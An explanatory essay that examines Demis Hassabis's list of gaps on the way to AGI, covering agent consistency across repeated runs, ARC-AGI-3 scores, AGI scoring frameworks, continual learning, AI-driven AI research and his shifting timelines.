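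The team also made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data that agents received. Most agents handled these faults well. Surprisingly, broken tools did less harm than rewording a request, such as saying "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Developers have probably trained agents to retry a failed call, whereas a misunderstood request produces no error message.

### Repeating the same task

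GPT-5.5 completed 62.8% of the tasks on one of the two Princeton benchmarks and 79.5% on the other, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. Rewording the tasks lowered its accuracy by only 5%, but its consistency over five runs was 0.71. Under the consistency formula, that score implies that the model had mixed results on between 30% and 45% of the tasks, and that two runs picked at random would have disagreed on about 18% of all tasks.

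The variation comes from the hardware as well as from the random choice of tokens. Rabanser's team turned off that random choice wherever the developer allowed it, and results still varied. Chips round sums slightly differently depending on the order in which they add the numbers, and this order can depend on how many other requests a server is handling. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model outputs, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

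Over two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only a little. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more ways to approach a task. (An early version of the study made agents look worse still, because a faulty formula gave every task with mixed results a consistency of zero.)

The study includes no models newer than GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Two tests from the autumn suggest that consistency now depends heavily on the kind of work. *cua-speedrun* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra, at a low reasoning setting, operate a computer. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on a harder set of tasks. Each system attempted every task five times.

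| | GPT-6 Astra, 50 tasks | Claude Sonnet, 87 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 42 | 12 |
| Solved sometimes | 2 | 12 |
| Never solved | 6 | 63 |

Astra's consistency is 0.97, so a developer would know almost exactly what it can do after one run. The Sonnet agent solved 24 tasks at least once, but it solved 12 of those only some of the time, and a developer could not have identified those 12 from a single run.

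Leading models are also unreliable on difficult technical work. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents have to rebuild an electronic circuit by experimenting with its pins. GPT-6 Astra passed 27.8% of the tasks in both of two runs, and 38.9% when it had guidance on the circuit's function. Claude Opus 5.5 passed a third of the tasks in both runs, with or without guidance. *Unsatz* (2026) asked agents to make a scientific discovery and repeated the tasks with DeepSeek and Gemini. Agents that succeeded at first succeeded again 70% of the time, while those that failed at first later succeeded only 6% of the time.

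Variation between repeated runs also makes small differences between models hard to detect. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that, on a well-known set of 500 programming tasks, a researcher needs about nine runs of the whole set to confirm a gain of two percentage points and about 36 to confirm a gain of one point. A one-point lead after a single run is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better.

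### Games that people find easy

Until this summer, simple games gave some of the clearest evidence of a gap between subjects. ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026) is a set of small turn-based games without instructions or words. The player has to find out what each control does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People could solve all the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

This does not mean that everyone could solve every game. Ten people tried each one, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it, according to a passage that brianpeiris posted on a forum. Many games had six or more successful players.

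In the spring, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, studied 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a common failure in which a model correctly saw what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked. Scores then rose very quickly.

| Model | Period in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% |
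| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 | Early July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Late July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 100% |

The figures from July onwards are in ARC Prize's *Results*. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a new high of 30%, which was beaten in less than six weeks. The new models also learn quickly. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

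That result depended on how ARC connected the model to the game. In the standard set-up, which is the same for all models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote, and its best score was 62.7%. When an OpenAI feature also let it keep its earlier reasoning between moves, it reached 99.9%. At the low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5% with notes alone and 98% when it also kept its reasoning. The games and the model's weights were the same each time. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should need only the notes.

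People argued about such settings in July, when OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol could beat Claude Opus 5 with two more of them. The Decoder reported that Chollet accepted general-purpose settings available to all customers but ruled out software built for the test.

Smaller models still do much worse on games than on static puzzles. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scores 96.5% on the first ARC test and 81.7% on the second, both of which use static puzzles, but 2.55% on the games in ARC-AGI-3. The leading models' results on ARC-AGI-3 no longer support Hassabis's complaint. ARC Prize does not regard their performance as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear endings, unlike most real work.

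### Scoring AGI ability by ability

A single test can reveal only one gap, so two groups have tried to map them all. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. It adapts tests that psychologists use on people and awards up to ten points for each ability.

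| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Storing new long-term memories is by far the weakest ability, with neither model scoring a point. This is consistent with the importance Hassabis gives to continual learning and memory. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total score, because a system could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia. They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a long context window can stand in for long-term memory, and a search engine for reliable recall.

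GPT-5's scores are more than a year old. It scored zero on adaptation, the ability to work out an unstated rule from feedback, and ARC-AGI-3 tests something very similar. A current model would probably do better. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) praises the framework for its long-established tests and precise comparison group, but notes that it doesn't specify whether a system must act on its own or only when prompted.

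Burnell's team at Google DeepMind included Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg. Their list also has ten entries, including attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition. They propose giving private tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then plotting where each system falls among the people in each ability. They have not yet scored a real system, and the profiles in their paper are hypothetical. They identify large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public Google contest to fill these gaps.

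The two groups would judge an assistant with saved notes differently. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including its built-in tools, so notes that work would count as memory. Hendrycks and colleagues would be more likely to call them a contortion. Neither framework scores consistency as a separate ability. Burnell's team treats variation between runs as a source of uncertainty in the results, and Hendrycks's team recommends rewording the test to check that a developer has not trained on it. A system could therefore have an excellent profile in both frameworks and still be unreliable in the way that worries Hassabis.

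### Where the gaps come from

Hassabis said in December that different failures have different causes, and that researchers can fix each one and then see what is left.

His own example was counting letters. The software that splits text into tokens might divide "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The network receives a number for each piece instead of ten letters, so it can count the r's only if it has learned how each piece is spelled. Burnell and colleagues also link tokenization to the trouble models have with slightly altered text. The tokenization explanation is well supported, but it covers a narrow group of failures, and developers have found ways around the problem. On Hendrycks's test, GPT-4 got no marks for recognising letters and GPT-5 got full marks.

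Uneven training data explains more of the unevenness. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode a simple cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the procedure is the same. Its answers depended partly on what people usually write. The video models that predicted familiar speeds well and unfamiliar ones badly had a similar problem. GPT-5's profile also fits this explanation, since its three best abilities are knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, all of which the internet covers extensively.

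Reinforcement learning may widen the gap. As Hassabis pointed out, a program can check answers in mathematics and code, so developers can produce almost unlimited practice in those fields. Nobody can automatically check whether an essay is wise. The results fit this explanation, including METR's finding that models were poor at designing evaluations. But the training text also covers mathematics and code well, so these results can't separate the two causes. A better test would give two copies of one model the same amount of reinforcement learning, one only on checkable tasks and the other on a broad mixture, and compare their performance across tasks.

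Models' inability to learn from experience explains why gaps persist more than how they arise. A model with fixed weights may repeat a mistake with the next user after being corrected, and keeping past work in the context window gave only modest average gains in Continual Learning Bench. But developers can close a gap by releasing new models, even if none of them learns after release. Every model in the ARC-AGI-3 table had fixed weights while it played, and scores still rose from under 1% to 100% with new releases.

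### Why 95% of a task is not enough

At Davos, Hassabis told Bloomberg's Emily Chang that people can't hand a task to AI and forget about it unless the AI can do all of it. "It's no good for it to be good at 95% of that task," he said. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) explains that he was disputing Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

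Suppose a clerk writes a monthly report with ten parts, each of which takes an hour. One agent does nine parts perfectly and always gets the same half of the tenth wrong. The clerk knows where the errors will be and redoes only that half, so the agent saves nine and a half hours.

Another agent gets each part right 95% of the time, but its mistakes can turn up anywhere, so the clerk has to check every part. If the mistakes are independent, all ten parts are right only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), and about five of the year's 12 reports contain a mistake. If checking takes 15 minutes a part and repairs take half an hour on average, the report takes three hours instead of ten. This helps a great deal, but the clerk has not handed over the task. The agent saves no time if checking a part takes as long as writing it.

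For an unchecked report to be right 95% of the time, each part has to be right 99.5% of the time, which means cutting the error rate by about 90%. Without that cut, fewer reports would be wrong if mistakes came in clusters, such as when one misread instruction ruins several parts, but at least 5% would still be wrong.

It would also help the clerk if the agent could flag its likely mistakes. If the two parts it was least sure of contained 90% of its mistakes, the clerk could check those parts in half an hour, and the finished report would be right about 95% of the time. Current agents are not that good at identifying their mistakes. Rabanser's team measured how often an agent was more confident about a task it had completed than about one it had failed. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-5.5 scored 74%, and none of the 15 agents scored above 75%.

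Hassabis is therefore right mainly about work that nobody checks. Rabanser and colleagues say that an agent with a 90% success rate may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works on its own. Programmers adopted AI widely while it was unreliable, because they review its code before using it.

### Whether people are any more even

People also perform unevenly, and the wording of a problem affects them too. In 1982, Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a logic puzzle that asked which cards to turn over to test a rule. Almost nobody solved it when the rule was about letters and numbers, but about three-quarters did when it was about the legal drinking age, although the logic was identical.

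Most people would also fail a strict test of evenness. One of Burnell's hypothetical systems beats the median person in all ten abilities. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would do the same. Scores on mental tests tend to be correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, only one person in 11 would do it. A standard that ten out of 11 people fail is a strange test of whether a machine has general intelligence. Hassabis's demand that a general intelligence have no such holes has the same problem.

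The reply is that people's gaps are easier to predict and work around. Someone who can win a medal at a mathematical olympiad can almost certainly count the letters in a word, so an employer can test a few abilities and assume many others. The employer can infer much less from a model's exam score, because tasks that seem equally easy to a person may not be equally easy for the model. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* makes the related point that people call a colleague reliable for more than being right most of the time.

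People in the same job also have different weaknesses, so one accountant can catch another's mistake. Copies of a model share the same weights, so a second copy checking the first may miss the same mistake.

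## Whether the gaps need new ideas or more scale

Hassabis gave even odds that scaling existing techniques, with incremental innovation, would supply the missing abilities. His estimate covered all the gaps together, but they have been closing at very different speeds.

### How far each gap has closed

| Gap | Do newer models narrow it? | Working prototypes | In released products | Depends most on |
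|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | Barely, on the results from the spring | Sparse updates and sleep-like consolidation, in models of up to eight billion parameters | Saved notes; the weights stay fixed | Consistency |
| Memory | Yes for finding things in long texts, less for combining them | Titans, fixed-state layers, searchable stores | Long windows, search and notes | Continual learning, for skills |
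| Long-term planning | Quickly where a program can check the work, slowly elsewhere | Teams of planning and working agents | Programming agents | Memory, consistency and world models |
| Consistency | Slowly | None that works across all tasks | Automatic tests and retries | Continual learning |
| World models | Pictures improve quickly; physical accuracy is unclear | Dreamer 4, V-JEPA 2 | Genie 4, as a separate product | Memory |

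Continual learning is the gap most likely to need a new idea, because a larger Claude model gained no more from experience than a smaller one. The evidence for scale is strongest for planning, at least in programming and mathematics, where models built with the same general recipe have completed much longer tasks with each release.

Some progress came from changing the software around a model, rather than from new ideas or more scale. With the same weights, GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games once OpenAI's software let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

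### Which gaps hold back the others

Long-term planning depends on almost everything else in the table. For example, better consistency lets an agent finish longer tasks even if its planning doesn't improve.

World models depend on memory, as Genie 4's one-minute limit shows.

Continual learning depends on consistency because a system that learns from its own work has to judge reliably which work was good. Suppose an agent succeeds at 60 of 100 tasks and judges each result correctly 75% of the time. If it saves a lesson from each task it judges successful, it will save 45 from real successes and 10 from failures, so about 18% of its lessons will be wrong. If it then writes general rules from those lessons, the errors carry over to later tasks. This is less of a problem in programming, where tests can check the results, so continual learning may well arrive there first.

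Consistency depends on continual learning in turn, although developers can break this circle from outside by releasing new versions.

### Where scaling ends and a new idea begins

Hassabis's two possibilities overlap. In the January interview, as CMSWire transcribes it, he said that "when I say scaling up, that also involves innovation". He wanted Google to pursue scaling and new architectures "with maximum force" at the same time. If scaling is defined this broadly, it would be hard to say afterwards which side of the 50/50 bet had won. OpenAI's o1, for example, is hard to classify as either a new idea or more scale. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and Google had shown the value of written reasoning in 2022, but using reinforcement learning to train written reasoning changed what models could do.

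A more useful test is whether developers can add a change to an existing foundation model or must start again with a different design. Behrouz's team converted ordinary Llama models to learn at several speeds, and other researchers have added memory layers to models after training. Most of the prototypes in the table are such additions, which favours Hassabis's view that new parts will sit on top of foundation models. LeCun's world models are the main exception. The evidence is skewed, though, because far more researchers work on language models than on any replacement.

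Theory gives some support to the idea that prediction and planning could go a long way. In 2000 Marcus Hutter, who later joined DeepMind, defined an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce and gives each a starting weight:

weight = 2^(−length of the shortest program that produces it, in bits)

An environment that needs a 10-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits. AIXI adjusts the weights as observations come in, then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all environments. No other agent does better on average over environments weighted this way. Pre-training is partly similar, because a network that finds a shorter description of its data can predict the data better.

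However, no computer can run AIXI, and even simple approximations need impractical amounts of compute. The theory therefore does not show that a large predictor with a good planner must fail, or how much compute one would need. AIXI also updates its beliefs after every observation, so even this argument for scale applies to an agent that never stops learning.

*Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company considered AGI close. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), a 19 November essay for the institute, an in-house think tank, lists four routes from AGI to superintelligence: scaling models and data, technological paradigm shifts, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. These routes start from a working AGI, so they do not settle what is missing before it. But coordination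 is an option besides scale and new ideas, since a company could run many copies of a model it already has.

The gain depends on whether the copies make different mistakes. If 11 agents are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 75% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 60% of the time. Copies that share weights probably make mostly the same errors, at least on questions the model misunderstands.

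### Whether a system has to keep learning

Richard Sutton gives language models much less credit than Hassabis does. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton estimates that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also finds the term "continual learning" odd, because "all learning is continual".

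Sutton and Javed argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, an agent's knowledge is always approximate, and the agent has to keep revising it as its circumstances change. A larger model with fixed weights would approximate the world better but would still go out of date. They call synthetic training data "a big mistake".

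Sutton's figure of a quarter is hard to test because there is no agreed scale for intelligence. GPT-5 scored more than half of the available points on Hendrycks's framework, the closest thing to such a scale, but none for storing new long-term memories. The zero supports Sutton's diagnosis, but the total gives less support to his figure.

Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. That method restores plasticity but does not protect old knowledge. In 2024 Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, also at the University of Alberta, extended the idea to do both:

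new weight = old weight − step size × (slope of the loss + random noise) × (1 − usefulness)

Usefulness runs from 0 to 1. A weight with a usefulness of 1 does not change, so the network keeps what depends on it. A weight with a usefulness of 0 gets the full update plus some noise, so the network can use it to learn something new. This is a plausible solution, but the networks in those experiments were tiny compared with a language model.

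Oak Lab's target is a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. At two bytes each, a trillion parameters take up two terabytes, which would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips. At full power those chips draw 17.5 kilowatts, nearly 900 times the target. So besides a new learning method, Oak Lab would need new hardware or a network that uses very few of its parameters at a time.

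Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, takes nearly the opposite view. In February 2026, he told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that continual learning might not be a barrier, because pre-training, reinforcement learning and learning within the context window could get most of the way to AGI without it. He did not dismiss continual learning, though, and thought laboratories had a good chance of solving it within a year or two.

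A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. That is a reasonable induction period for an office job that consists mostly of working with documents. A context window of that size holds only minutes of live video, so Amodei's argument is much weaker for a robot or for an assistant that watches its user work.

The experimental evidence is also mixed. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores, all from models with fixed weights, is good evidence for Amodei's view, but the modest gains from experience in Asawa's benchmark are evidence against it.

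Part of the dispute is about the goal. Amodei focused largely on what AI could do in the economy, and a model could automate a lot of work without learning from each job. Hassabis measures AGI against the human mind, which learns continually. A system that never learned after release would fail his definition even if it did most office work.

### AI that does AI research

If AI could do AI research, it might find the missing ideas itself. Hassabis said in May that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on systems that speed up their own development, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. He saw only "soft self-improvement" so far, meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. In January, in a discussion with Amodei published by the World Economic Forum, he had said it remained to be seen whether AI could complete the whole cycle of self-improvement without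 people.

The companies' figures have since become much larger. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September (Infobae, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). Daily code contributions per engineer in the third quarter were more than 45 times the 2024 level. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings from its own models.

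Writing 45 times as much code does not make research 45 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor f, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project speeds up by

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s + s/f)

If coding took 30% of a project's time and now takes a forty-fifth as long, the whole project goes 1.4 times as fast. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments to run, AI can at most double the project's speed, even if it does everything else instantly. Useful experiments need more compute as the models they are meant to inform get larger, so the supply of compute could limit the speedup in this way.

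The limit is less strict if more thinking can replace experiments. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated whether it can, using data on four AI companies. In their basic model, researchers and compute were good substitutes. When they accounted for the need for experiments to keep up with the size of leading models, the two became strong complements, so adding more of one helped little without more of the other.

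For example, suppose a laboratory gets the equivalent of a hundred times as many researchers but no more compute. If the rate of progress is proportional to √(researchers × compute), it increases tenfold. If the two are stronger complements, with progress proportional to 1 ÷ (1/researchers + 1/compute), it only about doubles.

AI could also get more from the same chips by choosing better experiments. Doubling the share of good ideas among those a laboratory tests would help as much as doubling its compute for experiments. But the evidence that AI can make this kind of contribution is the weakest, as METR's test of evaluation design showed.

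For the process to run away, each improvement must also make the next one come sooner. Suppose a company doubles the efficiency of its algorithms in 12 months, and can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total, so some other limit would stop them. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 15 months and the third almost 19, so progress slows down. Nobody has a good measurement of this ratio for AI research done by AI, and a shortage of experiments would raise it.

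*The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic warned in September that automating AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion, and urged governments to act.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Every forecaster in the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

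Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Even a doubling of research speed would fit four years of expected progress into two. But a speed-up that comes mostly from coding may level off once experiments take up most of the remaining time, so extrapolating from early gains is risky.

Some of the gaps also take time to study, however intelligent the researchers are. Testing whether an agent improves over a year of work with real customers takes at least a year, whereas a laboratory can test a new memory layer in a few days.

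### The Einstein test

An AI that runs experiments well might still fail to think of an idea worth testing. Hassabis has cared about this difference for years, and in January 2025 he asked whether a program that played Go like a world champion could have invented the game, and whether an AI could have come up with relativity from the information Einstein had.

Hassabis's Einstein test turns the question about relativity into an experiment by giving a system only the science known before a discovery. One version has a cut-off of 1901. In India in February 2026, he described another, in which the text stops in 1911 and the system has to find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

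In the Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) introduces, Hassabis credits AlphaGo with strategies that nobody had found in more than 2,000 years of play, but says there are further levels of creativity beyond that. AlphaGo found new moves within rules people had given it. Proving the Riemann hypothesis would also be at this level by his standard, because Riemann had supplied the conjecture.

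Hassabis did not include invention on his April list, although it is part of his definition of AGI. He may expect it to follow from other abilities, such as a good model of the physical world. Invention matters to him because DeepMind's original plan was to solve intelligence and then "use it to solve everything else", by which he meant the big questions in science. An AI that could only answer well-posed questions would leave much of that work to people.

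The test would be hard to run fairly. Researchers at the University of Zurich collected about 600 billion tokens of dated historical text for Ranke-4B, a family of language models whose earliest version is trained only on text up to 1913. Some of the collected text is from later decades, but even all of it would be enough for a model of only about 30 billion parameters under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter. Training that model would take less than a four-thousandth of the compute used for Grok 4. If it failed the test, the cause could be too little training data rather than an inability to produce new ideas.

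A prompt could also give away too much of the answer. Someone who asks for a theory of gravity in which matter curves space has already done much of Einstein's work. If the system produced 10,000 theories and a physicist picked the right one, the physicist would be using a century of hindsight.

General relativity is easier to score than most discoveries. Astronomers already knew that Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicted, and Einstein's equations gave that figure without any adjustment. The equations also predicted that the Sun bends passing starlight by about 1.75 arcseconds, which astronomers first tested in 1919. A system could commit to one theory and calculate both numbers from it. The bending of light is the better check because the right value was not in the training text; Einstein's 1911 paper gave only about half of it.

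Passing the Einstein test would be strong evidence that an AI can invent, but failing it would be little evidence against AGI, since hardly any physicist of the time would have passed. An AI that fails could still help close the other gaps if they need only incremental innovation. But if they need a new idea as important as the transformer, AI research may depend on an ability that no AI has yet shown.

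### Whether the list fits the forecast

Critics see a mismatch between Hassabis's list and his dates. He names several unsolved problems, most of them decades old, and allows that others may turn up, but he forecasts AGI within a few years. Suppose each of five gaps has a 70% chance of closing in five years. If the chances are independent, all five close with a probability of

0.7⁵ ≈ 17%

That is far from "a very good chance", and any gap that he has not thought of would lower it.

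The best reply is that the gaps are not independent. They share researchers and chips, and progress on one helps with others. Suppose the field's general approach has an even chance of working well. Each gap has a 95% chance of closing if it does and a 45% chance if it doesn't. Each gap's overall chance is still 70%, but the chance that all five close rises to about 40%.

The age of the problems is also a weaker objection than it looks. McCloskey and Cohen described catastrophic forgetting 37 years ago. A crude rule for a problem about which one knows nothing else is

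chance of a solution = coming effort ÷ (past effort + coming effort)

If effort is the same every year, the chance of a solution in the next five years is 5 ÷ 42, or 12%. If effort has doubled every two years and continues to do so, the next five years will contain 4.7 times as much work as all the years before, and the chance is 82%. The true chance is probably between the two, because laboratories spend far more than they used to, but much of the money goes to scaling and serving language models.

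His own numbers reveal a stronger objection. If "a very good chance" means 75%, and AGI would arrive within five years with a probability of 90% if no big ideas were necessary, then

0.75 = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × x

gives x = 60%. He would have to believe that, even if one or two big ideas are missing, researchers will probably find them, scale them up and build AGI with them in five years. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and ChatGPT appeared more than five years later. An idea that has to produce AGI by 2029 probably exists already in a paper or a laboratory, unless AI makes the path from idea to product much shorter.

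### How Hassabis's forecast changed

| Date | What he said | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Probably three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| December 2025 and January 2026 | Five to ten years | About 2031 to 2036 |
| Early April 2026 | A very good chance within five years | By April 2031 |
| Late April 2026 | Around 2030 | About 2030 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029 to 2031 |
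| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The December figure and the October dates are in 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), which summarises Hassabis's interview with the *Wall Street Journal*'s magazine. Stanford published its conversation with him in June, but it took place in the same week of May as Google's developer conference, so it is not a separate change of mind.

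In May he told his Stanford audience that he had become more confident because agents and their use of tools had started to become useful that year, and because several things he had expected to come later had arrived together. Axios reported that he was also more confident that the industry had found the right technical path.

The reason for the October change is less clear. Hunt quotes him as saying "I'm updating nearer and nearer" but notes that he named no specific technical advance. The public evidence had changed, most visibly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and so had his job. *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), from the news agency ANI, reports that he called AGI "close at hand" in August as he gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to concentrate on its wider development. Nolan linked the reorganisation to delayed models and prominent departures, so his optimism did not simply reflect an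 easy year at Google.

Hassabis told Axios that he had called the present the "foothills of the singularity" partly to make governments and economists prepare with more urgency. He was explaining his choice of words, not his predicted dates, but his forecast deserves a little more caution because he is trying to create urgency.

The October figure is less dramatic when compared with his earlier estimates. It falls inside the range he gave in January 2025, before he changed his estimate to five to ten years and then changed it back. It also didn't follow an announcement that the gaps had closed. When the DeepMind Institute opened in September, its directors said that AGI was near but that the technology still lacked consistency and creativity, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026).
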